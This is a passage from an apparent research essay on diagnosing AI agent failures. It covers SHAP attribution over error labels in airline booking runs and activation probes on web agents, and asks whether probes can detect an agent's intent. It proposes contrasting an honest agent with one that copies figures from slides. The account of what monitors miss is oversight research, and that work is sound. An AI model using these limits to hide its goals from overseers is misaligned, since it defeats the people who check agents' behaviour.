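A language model checked each of 50 runs of an airline booking agent for six kinds of problem. A simple model was then trained to predict success from the results, and SHAP was used to estimate how much each kind of problem influenced its predictions. Acting inconsistently with the user's goal had the largest average influence (0.47), followed by losing track of the task's state (0.42) and faulty tool use (0.42).

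This ranking describes the runs as a whole, so a developer has to use the marked trace to find which step of a particular run went wrong. Some marks had little to do with failure, since faulty tool use was more common in successful runs (45 percent) than in failed ones (32 percent). The agent may have recovered from these errors.

The comparison is limited because the job classifier and the booking agent do different things, and SHAP was never applied to the agent's individual decisions. In a second set of 33 web tasks, the wrong tool was chosen only in failed runs, but just two runs succeeded. The results show that attribution is a poor substitute for reading the trace, but not how well attribution would work on a single tool call.

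### Whether any of this identifies intent

These methods mostly predict errors, and none of their labels describes the agent's goal. The labels were whether an action was on the page, whether a task required a tool, whether continuations succeeded, and which step annotators blamed. In the revenue example, a perfect error probe would detect that the query had the wrong year, but its output would be the same whether the agent was careless, copying the draft slide or trying to finish quickly. Chaduvula and colleagues did count a "goal" problem, but it was a language model's judgment of the agent's actions.

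The web-agent study comes closest to detecting intent. A probe could often predict that an action would be invalid before the agent had written anything, and steering changed what the agent did. When the agent was partway through writing an action and had to name a page element, the model's later layers often favored words such as "Search". This is some evidence that the choice of action had begun to form before the agent wrote it. It doesn't show the purpose of the search or whether the agent would pursue the same goal by other means.

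To test for intent, researchers would need runs where agents with different goals take the same actions. They could train one agent to report true figures and another to copy figures from slides, then record both agents on tasks where the slides are correct. A probe that distinguished the two agents would be useful only if its score also predicted what each agent did when the slides were wrong. They would also have to rule out that the probe was detecting something simpler than the goal, such as an instruction that only one agent received, and check that it still worked after hundreds of steps and a change of prompt format.

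Such a probe would also need access to the agent's own activations. Outsiders don't have this access for most commercial models, and the investigators of the Hugging Face attack lacked it for most of the agents. They could have given the transcripts to another model and probed that one, but its activations would be evidence of how that model interpreted the transcripts, and it would be working from the same gaps and misleading descriptions as any other reader.
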